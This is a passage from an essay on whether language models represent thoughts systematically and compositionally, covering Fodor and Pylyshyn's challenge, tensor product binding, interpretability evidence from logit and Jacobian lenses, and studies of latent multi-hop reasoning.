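2. This calls for an explanation, because the two abilities could have been separate. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.
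3. Symbols explain it. If the thought that John loves the girl is built from parts for John, loving and the girl, then a mind that can have this thought already has everything it needs for the reverse.
4. Networks do not explain it. A node for one thought implies nothing about whether there is a node for the other, so a network could just as easily have one without the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought. It could still be built out of one, since a network can implement a symbol system.

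They expect animals to be systematic too, and would find it strange if an animal could be trained to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. The same issue arises with inference, since nothing about networks in general rules out a mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or one that makes such inferences only from premises it acquired on a particular day of the week.

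Systematicity does not apply to vocabulary. A person can know the word "cat" without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. So a model that can give the opposite of "small" but not of "taciturn" is unsystematic only if it understands "opposite of" and "taciturn" but cannot represent their combination.

The third step also requires each part to contribute the same meaning wherever it occurs. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. Some connectionists had suggested that a concept's representation varies with context and that the variants only resemble each other. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that resemblance is not enough to make the inference valid. "Furrier than" resembles "slower than" because both are transitive, but an argument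 that mixes the two is invalid.

### A language with four sentences

If a network gives the right answer for every combination, it might seem to have met the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain why it has not, using an imaginary language with exactly four sentences:

aRa, aRb, bRa, bRb.

One could read R as "sees", and a and b as Ann and Bill. The simplest way for a network to handle this language is probably to list all four sentences. A speaker with this list would behave perfectly systematically, because anyone who understood "Ann sees Bill" would also understand "Bill sees Ann".

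Suppose that every speaker has all four sentences. A rule that puts any term on either side of R explains this, since two terms and one relation give 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 sentences. The list does not explain it, because a list could include or leave out each of the four sentences, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible lists. Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that the speakers' brains may physically store a list, but they argue that we need the symbolic description to see why the list is complete.

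The explanation does not guarantee systematicity, because someone could write a rule that allows *a* only in first position. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore say that symbol systems are systematic *by default*. The restricted rule is more complicated than the unrestricted one, so a theorist would need a reason to adopt it.

A language model could answer all four combinations of two relations (opposite and synonym) and two contents ("small" and "hot") from a list. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) complain in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that researchers often claim to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn but test only behaviour. Behaviour can count as evidence if a task is impossible without systematic representations, but such tasks are hard to design. The antonym swaps avoid this problem by changing the model's internal activity, but they don't show what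 kind of internal parts the model has.

### Why a set of features is not a sentence

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a proposal that looks a good deal like the features in today's attribution graphs. A network might represent the belief that John loves Mary as a set of active features:

{John-subject, loves, Mary-object}.

Set membership doesn't show which features form a constituent. Any selection of the features for "John loves Mary" is a subset, including {John-subject, Mary-object}, which doesn't correspond to any phrase in the sentence. The labels are also misleading, because if "John-subject" and "John-object" are both basic features, they have no more in common with each other than either has with "has a handle". A network could then have the features for "John loves Mary" without those for "Mary loves John".

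A worse problem arises with two facts at once. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would be

{John-subject, loves, Mary-object, Bill-subject, hates, Sally-object}.

The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary gives exactly the same set of features. One could add more specific features, such as being the person who loves Mary, but the network would need a vast number of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn say it would need roughly as many as there are sentences in a language, and they cite an estimate that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

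The same difficulty affects opposites. A model asked for the opposite of "small" and a synonym of "hot" needs features for opposite, synonym, small and hot. It needs the same four for a synonym of "small" and the opposite of "hot". A model that had only a set of active features could not tell the two requests apart.

### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out to show that a network's activity can have this kind of structure. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes his method in full. The method divides a structure into *roles*, which are places in the structure, and *fillers*, which occupy those places. In "the opposite of small", "opposite" fills the relation role and "small" fills the argument role, the place for the thing the relation applies to.

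Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network takes their *tensor product*, written ⊗, which consists of every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role:

(f₁, f₂) ⊗ (r₁, r₂) = (f₁r₁, f₁r₂, f₂r₁, f₂r₂).

The network then represents the whole structure by adding up its bindings:

structure = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Let the fillers be opposite = (2, 1) and small = (1, 3), and let the roles be relation = (1, 1) and argument = (1, −1). The bindings are

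opposite ⊗ relation = (2, 2, 1, 1)

small ⊗ argument = (1, −1, 3, −3)

and their sum, which represents "the opposite of small", is

(3, 1, 4, −2).

To recover the filler of a role, take the dot product of each half of this vector with the role vector and divide by 2. For the relation role,

(3 · 1 + 1 · 1) / 2 = 2 and (4 · 1 − 2 · 1) / 2 = 1,

which gives back (2, 1), or "opposite". For the argument role,

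(3 · 1 − 1 · 1) / 2 = 1 and (4 · 1 + 2 · 1) / 2 = 3,

which gives back (1, 3), or "small". The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles (their dot product is 0), so reading one role picks up nothing from the other. The division by 2 corrects for the length of the role vectors. Roles that are not at right angles also work, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but the network then needs slightly different vectors to read them.

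The sum also records which filler is in which role. Putting "small" in the relation role and "opposite" in the argument role gives (3, −1, 4, 2), a different vector. Adding the two fillers without their roles would give (3, 4) either way.

Two phrases at once still cause trouble. If the network adds its vector for "the opposite of small" to its vector for "a synonym of hot", the total is

opposite ⊗ relation + synonym ⊗ relation + small ⊗ argument + hot ⊗ argument,

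and "a synonym of small" plus "the opposite of hot" has the same total. Smolensky points out the underlying limitation using the strings ax, bx, ay and by, which share so many bindings that their vectors can't all be independent of one another. But his method can be applied to its own results, and this offers a way out. The network can bind each complete phrase to a further role, such as "first request" or "second request", before adding them.

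The same step allows nesting. In "the opposite of the opposite of small", the argument of the outer relation is itself a phrase:

opposite ⊗ relation + (opposite ⊗ relation + small ⊗ argument) ⊗ argument.

With the vectors above, the outer relation takes 4 numbers and the inner phrase takes 8, and each further level doubles the size. A network of fixed size therefore eventually runs out of room, although Smolensky shows that this happens gradually.

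Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network without structured representations fails to explain systematicity, and that a network with them merely implements a Classical system. Smolensky wanted a third option. He thought that a network that only imitated a symbol system would be just as brittle. In his view, symbols usefully describe what a network represents, but the processing consists of many units satisfying many soft constraints in parallel.

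### Whether the parts can be causes

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin reply that tensor products do not have constituents in the required sense. When a Classical machine writes a complex symbol, it also writes each of the symbol's parts. When a network represents "the opposite of small" as (3, 1, 4, −2), those four numbers are its only activity. It has no separate activity for the vector (1, 3), which represents "small", or for the binding (1, −1, 3, −3). They conclude that these components are just a way of describing the total and cannot cause anything, because they are not there.

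Philosophers have disagreed about this reply. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky and argues that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a Classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but maintains that their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample.

Interventions on networks make this dispute partly testable. In the example, if hot = (4, 0), subtracting the binding for "small" and adding one for "hot" changes the vector to (6, −2, 1, 1). Reading the relation role still gives (2, 1), and reading the argument role now gives (4, 0). These readings require only weighted sums, which units in a network compute. If later units read the vector this way, changing only the "small" component will change what they do. On a common account of causation, this is enough to make the component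 a cause.

Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the researcher has changed the whole vector, and that (3, 1, 4, −2) is also the sum of infinitely many other pairs of vectors. That is true, but most of those pairs would be useless for predicting what the network does next. In the antonym swaps, features from one English prompt changed the answer in the expected way in three languages. An arbitrary division of the activity would be unlikely to do that. The objection about sums also applies less clearly to Claude, whose features for "small" and for the antonym relation were on different tokens.

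Interventions can give good evidence that the parts have causal effects. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also required a Classical system's behaviour to depend on how the parts are arranged. Replacing "small" with "hot" changes a part but not the arrangement, so it doesn't test this requirement.

A network can also contain the right parts and fail to use them. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned a task that involved recombining hidden variables. The researchers could decode the variables from the network's activity, but the network did not use them on combinations unlike those in its training, and it failed on those combinations. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

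### Aizawa's objection

According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026), Fodor and McLaughlin complained that connectionism is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic networks. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa showed that the same is true of symbol systems. He imagined a machine that builds sentences from the words "John", "Mary", "Jane", "loves", "hates" and "fears". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of these with the names swapped. The sentences are fully compositional, yet the machine can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John.

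A recursive grammar, which can apply its rules repeatedly, does not solve the problem because it guarantees only some systematic connections. If it can form a sentence S, it may also be able to form "not S" and "not not S", but a grammar that can form "John loves Mary" is not guaranteed to form "Mary loves John". Aizawa showed that for any finite set of sentences, one can write a recursive grammar that produces some of them and leaves out others.

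Aizawa compared adding an assumption to rule out such gaps with what Ptolemy did in astronomy. From Earth, Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the centre, accounted for this by tying their motion to the Sun's, though his theory would have allowed them to move independently. In Copernicus's system, it follows directly from their orbits being smaller than the Earth's. Aizawa thinks a connectionist who adds an assumption to guarantee systematicity is in Ptolemy's position, and that the Classical theorist is too.

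Goodale and Mascarenhas's phrase "by default" is a partial answer. Aizawa's machine is possible, but its program needs special restrictions that a simpler program would not need. Much of the explanation therefore depends on simplicity, not on compositionality alone. A connectionist could also appeal to simplicity, since it is the usual reason for expecting a network to learn separate parts.

Eponon and colleagues extend the criticism to current AI, arguing that techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, are also additions like Ptolemy's. They may be right about explanation, but such a technique can still make a particular model more systematic.

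For language models, Aizawa's objection means that compositionality and systematicity need separate tests. A model might build "the opposite of small" from parts and still be unable to build a closely related phrase, so failure on the related phrase would not prove that the model had memorised the phrases it can handle.

### Have neural networks met the challenge?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that neural networks have not met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which they take to require both representations built from parts and operations that respond to how the parts are arranged. In their view, refuting Fodor and Pylyshyn would take a training method that reliably produced networks with both, since the two never denied that someone could build a single such network.

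Woydt and colleagues, like Goodale and Mascarenhas, base their case largely on the failures of one small network, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained on an artificial language and presented as an answer to the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas also claim that current networks with general-purpose designs neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their experiments are too narrow to support the claim about behaviour, especially for large language models. Their claim about explanation does not depend on those experiments and is harder to dismiss.

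On the other side, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks are about as compositional as people when both face the same tests. They cite a language model that wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have been in its training data. Even with GPT-2, an older model, about 67% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure not found in any training sentence. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that misspellings or unusual capitalisation can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. But people are not perfectly systematic either, and networks trained to imitate them can predict their mistakes better than a purely symbolic model does.

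They still see symbols as useful for describing the problem a network solves. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they distinguish that problem from the procedure the network uses to solve it. Symbols describe the problem because networks learn from data produced by symbolic systems such as language, logic and computer code, but the network's own procedure may only approximate those symbols. This also suggests an explanation of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not consider, which is that a network becomes systematic because it learns from systematic material.

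The two sides disagree partly about what the challenge was. Fodor and Pylyshyn relied solely on what people can say and understand to infer that people have structured representations. Griffiths and colleagues reply that this inference is no longer convincing once networks can do similar things. Goodale and Mascarenhas think this reply does not address the challenge, which was to explain why minds with arbitrary gaps do not exist. A language model's behaviour could satisfy Griffiths and colleagues without explaining how the model handles "the opposite of small". But Griffiths and colleagues also call for more work on the internal mechanisms of networks, and allow that some networks may implement symbol systems.

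### Role, order and nesting

Someone who holds that separable features are not yet constituents could be persuaded otherwise by experiments that vary the structure and keep the ingredients the same.

To test whether a model represents roles, a researcher could ask it for the opposite of "small" and a synonym of "hot", and look for the activity that pairs each relation with its word. Swapping only this pairing should change the answers from "large" and "boiling" to "little" and "cold". The two relations and two words would be the same before and after, so they could not explain the change.

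Testing whether a model represents order requires a different example, because being opposites works in both directions. If "large" is the opposite of "small", then "small" is the opposite of "large", so this example would not reveal a model that confused the two directions. A better test is whether a model distinguishes "the teacher of Anna's mother" from "the mother of Anna's teacher". Language models do have the information they need to do this. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that attention heads alone would treat a text as an unordered collection of words, but models also receive a signal that marks each word's position. It remains to be shown how they use word order to represent which thing stands in which relation to which. Vegner and colleagues point to experiments that found vectors large models use to bind entities together. These experiments used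 sentences whose subject and object could not be exchanged, so they did not test systematicity.

Behaviour alone would be weak evidence here. Vegner and colleagues adopt a scale proposed by the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley. At the lowest level, a system understands new combinations of familiar words, but only when each word is in a position it occupied in training. At the highest level, the system understands a word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training, even inside an embedded clause. Researchers rarely know everything in a large language model's training data, so they usually cannot tell which level a correct answer demonstrates. To find out, they would have to train a model on text they control or examine the model's internal activity.

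Nesting is the most demanding test. A model that registered only which features were active would treat "the opposite of the opposite of small" the same as "the opposite of small", since both contain "opposite" and "small", and would answer "large". The correct answer is "small", but a model could also produce that answer by copying the word from the question or by learning that two opposites cancel out. The researcher would therefore need to find the model's internal result for the inner phrase, "large", and replace it with "cold". If the outer relation applies to that result, the answer should change to "hot". With "large" left in place, replacing the outer "opposite" with "first letter" should give "l" rather than the "s" of "small".

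The model should also use the same relation part for "opposite" and "opposite of the opposite". If it used an unrelated feature for each, it would need yet another for three opposites in a row, and its stock of basic features would keep growing, as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

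## The view that models compose some tasks and answer others directly

Any two-step question, such as "the opposite of the opposite of small", has an intermediate result that researchers can look for inside the model. The third view is that models compute this result for some tasks and answer others directly, even when the tasks have the same form.

The evidence comes mainly from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* by Khandelwal and Pavlick (October 2025). They gave language models 18 tasks of the form

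y = g(f(x)),

where f is the first step and g the second. In one task, f takes a word to its antonym and g translates the antonym into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, f takes a film to its director and g takes the director to a birth year, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. Other tasks involve arithmetic, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result.

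The prompts contain ten worked examples and a new x, but don't describe the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out the description because naming the two steps might lead the model to take them one at a time.

### Reading intermediate answers with the logit lens

A language model's prediction comes from multiplying its final vector by a table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W, which gives each token a score called a logit. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the residual stream h at an earlier layer:

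scores = W · norm(h)

"Norm" is the rescaling the model always applies before this multiplication. The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. If "authentic" ranks near the top at a middle layer and the model's final output is "auténtico", the residual stream probably contains the antonym at that layer.

Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each intermediate answer by its reciprocal rank (1 ÷ rank), so a word in first place scores 1 and a word in twentieth place scores 0.05. They searched every layer, and every token from the start of x to the end of the prompt, and kept the highest score. Some tasks allow two routes, and an intermediate answer on either route counted. To get from "philosophical" to the German "praktisch", for example, a model could find the antonym "practical" and translate it, or translate first and then find the antonym of "philosophisch".

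Their main model was Llama 3 3B, and they analysed examples on which it got both steps and the final answer right. On the antonym task, the English antonym became prominent in the later layers, and then the Spanish word replaced it. On the film task, the director never appeared, although the model gave the correct birth year. They call this *direct* processing, in which the model reaches the final answer with no detectable trace of the intermediate one.

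In 82% of examples, the intermediate answer left either a strong trace, scoring at least 0.5, or almost none, scoring below 0.1. In four other models, this share was between 77% and 85%. Nearly every antonym-to-Spanish example had a strong trace and nearly every film example had almost none, while scores on the task of adding 100 and doubling were spread across the range.

The scale exaggerates the division between the two peaks, which makes them look like two separate mechanisms. Only ranks from third to tenth give scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a word in thirtieth place is unusually prominent, but its score is still close to zero.

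### When a single shift is enough

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model skips the intermediate step when it already represents the whole task in a simple way. They tested whether adding one fixed vector b could take every input in a task to its answer:

input vector of x + b ≈ output vector of g(f(x))

They estimated b from 100 examples and measured how closely it predicted the answers for the rest. The better this shift worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer. In Llama 3 3B, the fit of the shift accounted statistically for 65% of the variation in the trace between tasks (r² = 0.65). The average r² over all five models was 0.66.

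If one shift takes any film close to the right birth year, the model can roughly answer without identifying the director. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model learns to represent some relations well during training and composes these to handle the rest. "Film to director's birth year" might then be one of the model's basic relations, even though it takes two steps in English.

The correlation is suggestive but rests on only 12 tasks, because six others had too few usable examples. Three of the 12 are antonym tasks that differ only in the target language. A good fit could also arise because birth years resemble one another, so that a single shift lands near all of them without capturing anything about particular films. The second step alone also predicts the trace fairly well (r² = 0.51), while the first step alone hardly predicts it (r² = 0.02).

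### What a missing trace means

The director does not appear in the logit lens, either because the model did not compute it or because the model represented it in a form that the lens cannot decode. The lens assumes that the middle layers use the same format as the last layer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this assumption the lens's critical limitation.

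Results on the film task are also harder to interpret than those on the antonym task, because the study looked only for the first token of each intermediate answer. For an antonym this is often the whole word, but for Martin Scorsese it is probably just "Martin". A model could represent Scorsese as a particular person without making "Martin" a likely next word.

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a second decoding method, a *patchscope*. They inserted a vector from the original run into a separate prompt, which repeats each of several arbitrary words twice, and took the model's continuation as the reading. Tasks with a clear trace of the intermediate answer under the logit lens generally had one under the patchscope too, but the trace's correlation with the fixed shift fell from an r² of 0.65 to 0.30. The researchers suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to finding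 these intermediate answers. The size of the original correlation may also depend partly on the decoder.

They also used activation patching to test whether the intermediate answers affect the output. Suppose the model finds the German for the opposite of "excessive" in one run and the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus" in another. The researchers take the vector from which the intermediate answer is easiest to read in the German run and insert it into the Spanish run. If the vector carries the antonym "insufficient", and the model translates whatever antonym it receives into Spanish, the answer should move towards "insuficiente", which neither run would have produced alone.

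The Spanish translation of the new antonym rose by 0.20 on average on the study's measure, so the inserted vector carried an antonym that the rest of the run could use. Its German translation rose by 0.24, so the vector also carried either the German answer or the instruction to translate into German. Much of the effect was disruption, because the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, far more than either translation rose.

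In tasks whose first step is to find a product's manufacturer, patching had a smaller effect on examples with no visible trace of the manufacturer than on examples with one, as direct processing predicts. However, the researchers inserted the vector at only one layer and one relative position, chosen from examples with a strong trace, so they would have missed an intermediate answer held elsewhere. The method also requires two tasks with the same first step. No other task in the study goes from a film to its director, so the experiment does not cover the film task, which is the clearest case of direct processing.

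#### Evidence from a newer lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a correction to the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Their *Jacobian lens* multiplies the residual stream by a further matrix J before producing the scores:

scores = W · norm(J · h)

J describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts and over the current and later tokens. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity.

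The new lens gives further evidence that models compose opposites. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). On 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the unstated intermediate answer with another produced the corresponding final answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

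Other experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support a division between kinds of task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the lens's directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. To do so, it must have used some representation of the language that the swap could not alter. By the same reasoning, a model might use information about a director that the logit lens does not show.

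Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (November 2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, using the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and similar questions. At the city's name, the Jacobian lens typically showed the state from layer 7 of 34, and the logit lens only from layer 22. This delay alone would not have misled Khandelwal and Pavlick, who searched all the layers. But the lenses can also miss a word entirely. On a one-step antonym task, the Jacobian lens mostly failed to show the input word at its own position, and using the lens to exchange words succeeded for 1 pair in 100. Copying the whole vector from a prompt with a different word produced that word's antonym 80% of the time, so the vector contained information about the word that the model used but the lens could not isolate.

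The order in which answers appear can also mislead. For cities outside the United States, exchanging the country at the city's position changed the answer to the new country's capital in 98% of tests, although the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of examples, an order that suggests a memorised link between city and capital. Being able to read an intermediate answer at some position does not prove that the model uses it there, just as a successful probe does not. "Texas" was readable at the last token of the Dallas prompt, but exchanging it there did not produce the new state's capital.

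Longer questions raise a similar problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used a patchscope on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at around layer 4 on average, before the first intermediate answer at around layer 6. They did not see this reversal on two-step questions. They propose that models recall many related facts in parallel and select among them later, which fits neither a strict sequence of steps nor answering directly in a single step.

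Models can also compose factual answers, so the division is not simply between composing words and retrieving facts. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B used the country as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the actor Anna Faris's country. The model answered correctly in English but said "Toronto" in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the neurons for America and suppressed those for Canada, the Italian answer changed to "Washington".

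The case for composition on the antonym tasks is therefore fairly strong, since readings and interventions both support it. The case for direct processing on the film task is weaker, but it would become much stronger if researchers could swap one director for another, at every layer and position where the model might hold the name, without changing the birth year the model gives.

### The compositionality gap

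A model can know both steps and still fail to combine them. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the *compositionality gap* after finding it in the GPT-3 models. Among the examples where a model gets each step right separately,

gap = examples with a wrong combined answer ÷ all these examples.

If a model correctly names the directors of 100 films and gives the right birth year for each director, but answers correctly for only 60 of the films when asked for the birth year of the film's director, the gap is 40%. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured this gap on four tasks with 100 examples each.

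| Model | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 2024 | 72% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2025 | 74% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2025 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering, so their lower figures do not show that they combine facts better internally. Part of the gap may come from models having to guess the task. When the prompt described the task, the gap shrank faster with size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

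### Why the mechanism only weakly predicts accuracy

The strength of the trace of composition accounted for less than half of the variation in a model's accuracy between tasks. The figure was 22% in Llama 3 3B and ranged from 8% to 45% in the four other models.

A model can find the intermediate answer and still get the final answer wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick often saw a clear trace of the intermediate answer in examples that the model got wrong. Many errors in other studies look as if the model stopped after the first step. Gemma 3 4B answered "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa. The small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) made similar mistakes, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

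Direct processing can also be accurate if the model has learned the link between question and answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because the actor and the country often appear in the same texts, without working out the year. This shortcut works well for famous people but may fail for obscure ones.

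A model can find the right intermediate answer and still get the final answer wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a controlled experiment with an 8-layer transformer trained on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them combined into two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact was among those combined in training. Otherwise, its accuracy stayed near chance, even though its lower layers had found the intermediate answer.

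Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to what the upper layers learn. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers can find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. The upper layers therefore don't learn to look up that fact, as they would need to for the second step of a two-step question. When the researchers passed the model's vectors through the same layers twice, the second pass could use what the layers had learned for the first, and the model succeeded on every type of question they tested.

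### Recall without written reasoning in newer models

Models newer than those in the gap study combine facts much better without writing out any steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Ryan Greenblatt, January 2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, and the facts in each question are mostly unrelated, which makes shortcuts unlikely.

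GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 34%. The Opus 4 and Gemini figures were raised by *filler tokens*, which give the model more positions to compute over without stating any part of the answer. Here they were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% on two-step questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, but thought it less than 10% likely that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated its results.

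The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly but did worse than Opus 4 on the combined questions. Where a model learned the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) found that models failed to combine two facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine one such fact with one they already knew.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could handle about four or five reasoning steps, according to Rohan Subramani's post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* (2026). He wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, checking that neither used any reasoning tokens. One prompt gives a country's flag and asks for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to brew that country's national drink. Astra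 answered it correctly every time, and Sol did so 5% of the time.

Astra's accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. For another prompt, Astra had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and give the element with that atomic number. It always answered this version correctly. When the prompt identified Belgrade only as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70%. When it also replaced the Danube with the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, accuracy fell to 20%.

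Small models remain far behind larger ones. In the November 2026 study with the Hamlet example, three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters answered nearly every single-step question correctly but combined only 11 or 12 of 20 pairs. Combining facts can be difficult even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) used prompts stating, for example, that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. When the prompt contained three candidate years, 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens gave Bob's birth year correctly about half the time at best, compared with a third for guessing.

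Subramani wrote many of his questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers to the whole chains. It probably composes at least some of the steps internally, although we cannot tell which ones from its accuracy. He suspects that its *looped* design helps, because running the same layers more than once gives the model more chances to look up facts. He says OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Zhang and colleagues' result makes Subramani's explanation plausible, but their model was tiny, and testing the idea on Astra would require access to its internals.

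## What does changing one part at a time prove?

In the antonym swaps, replacing the relation, the content or the language inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed only that aspect of the answer. How much this proves depends on what counts as a part. Linguists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when a proof showed that any assignment of meanings can be recast as a compositional one.

### How to make any language compositional

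The proof is in Zadrozny's *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), and it works by letting meanings be as abstract as necessary. One of his examples is a language with only five expressions: "high", "wall", "seas", "high wall" and "high seas". A high wall is a wall that is high, but the high seas are the open sea, so "high" seems to contribute its usual meaning to only one of the two phrases. Zadrozny replaces the meaning of "high" with a list:

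- by itself: high
- combined with the meaning of "wall": a wall that is high
- combined with the meaning of "seas": the open sea

To find the meaning of "high seas", one looks up "seas" in the list for "high". If μ stands for the new meanings, then

μ(high seas) = μ(high)(μ(seas)),

which is what the definition of compositionality requires, and the first line of each list preserves the old meaning. The general theorem does this for every expression in a language at once. A word's list may then have to contain itself, because nothing stops a word from combining with itself, so Zadrozny uses a version of set theory that permits this.

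The same trick works for opposites if we define the meaning of "opposite of" as a stored table that maps "small" to "large", "hot" to "cold", and so on. "The opposite of small" then has a relation part and a content part, but the relation part is just that table.

Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier replied in 1998 that Zadrozny's lists are not the meanings he started with, so he had not shown that the original semantics was compositional. They added that if recovering the old meanings is enough, one might as well let every expression stand for itself and look up its meaning afterwards. Lappin and Zadrozny answer in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* that semanticists have routinely replaced simple meanings with functions since Montague. They also prove that synonyms can be given the same list, where two words are synonyms if one can always replace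 the other without changing the meaning of the whole.

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, shows how little the result requires. Pair each expression with its old meaning:

new meaning of a = (a, old meaning of a).

No two expressions now mean the same, so the language is compositional simply because it has no synonyms to swap. Westerståhl thinks that Zadrozny's lists avoid counterexamples in much the same way. If "big" and "large" were exact synonyms but their opposites differed in meaning, that would be a counterexample to compositionality. Zadrozny's construction removes it by giving the two words different lists, although nobody has found any difference between their meanings. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that any compositional account would have to separate the two words, and that their critics are adding a requirement to the definition. But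 the requirement is reasonable, because compositionality rules something out only if the meanings and the syntax are fixed beforehand.

Zadrozny's own remedy is to restrict the functions that may combine meanings, which he illustrates with numerals. If 725 is divided into 72 and 5, its value is 10 × 72 + 5, and the same formula works for every numeral. If it is divided into 7 and 25, the 7 must be multiplied by 100, whereas in 75 it must be multiplied by 10. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial, meaning a formula built by adding and multiplying, gives the right value for every numeral divided this second way. So whether the numerals are compositional depends on where one divides them and which formulas one allows, even though their values stay the same.

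### Every network implements every algorithm

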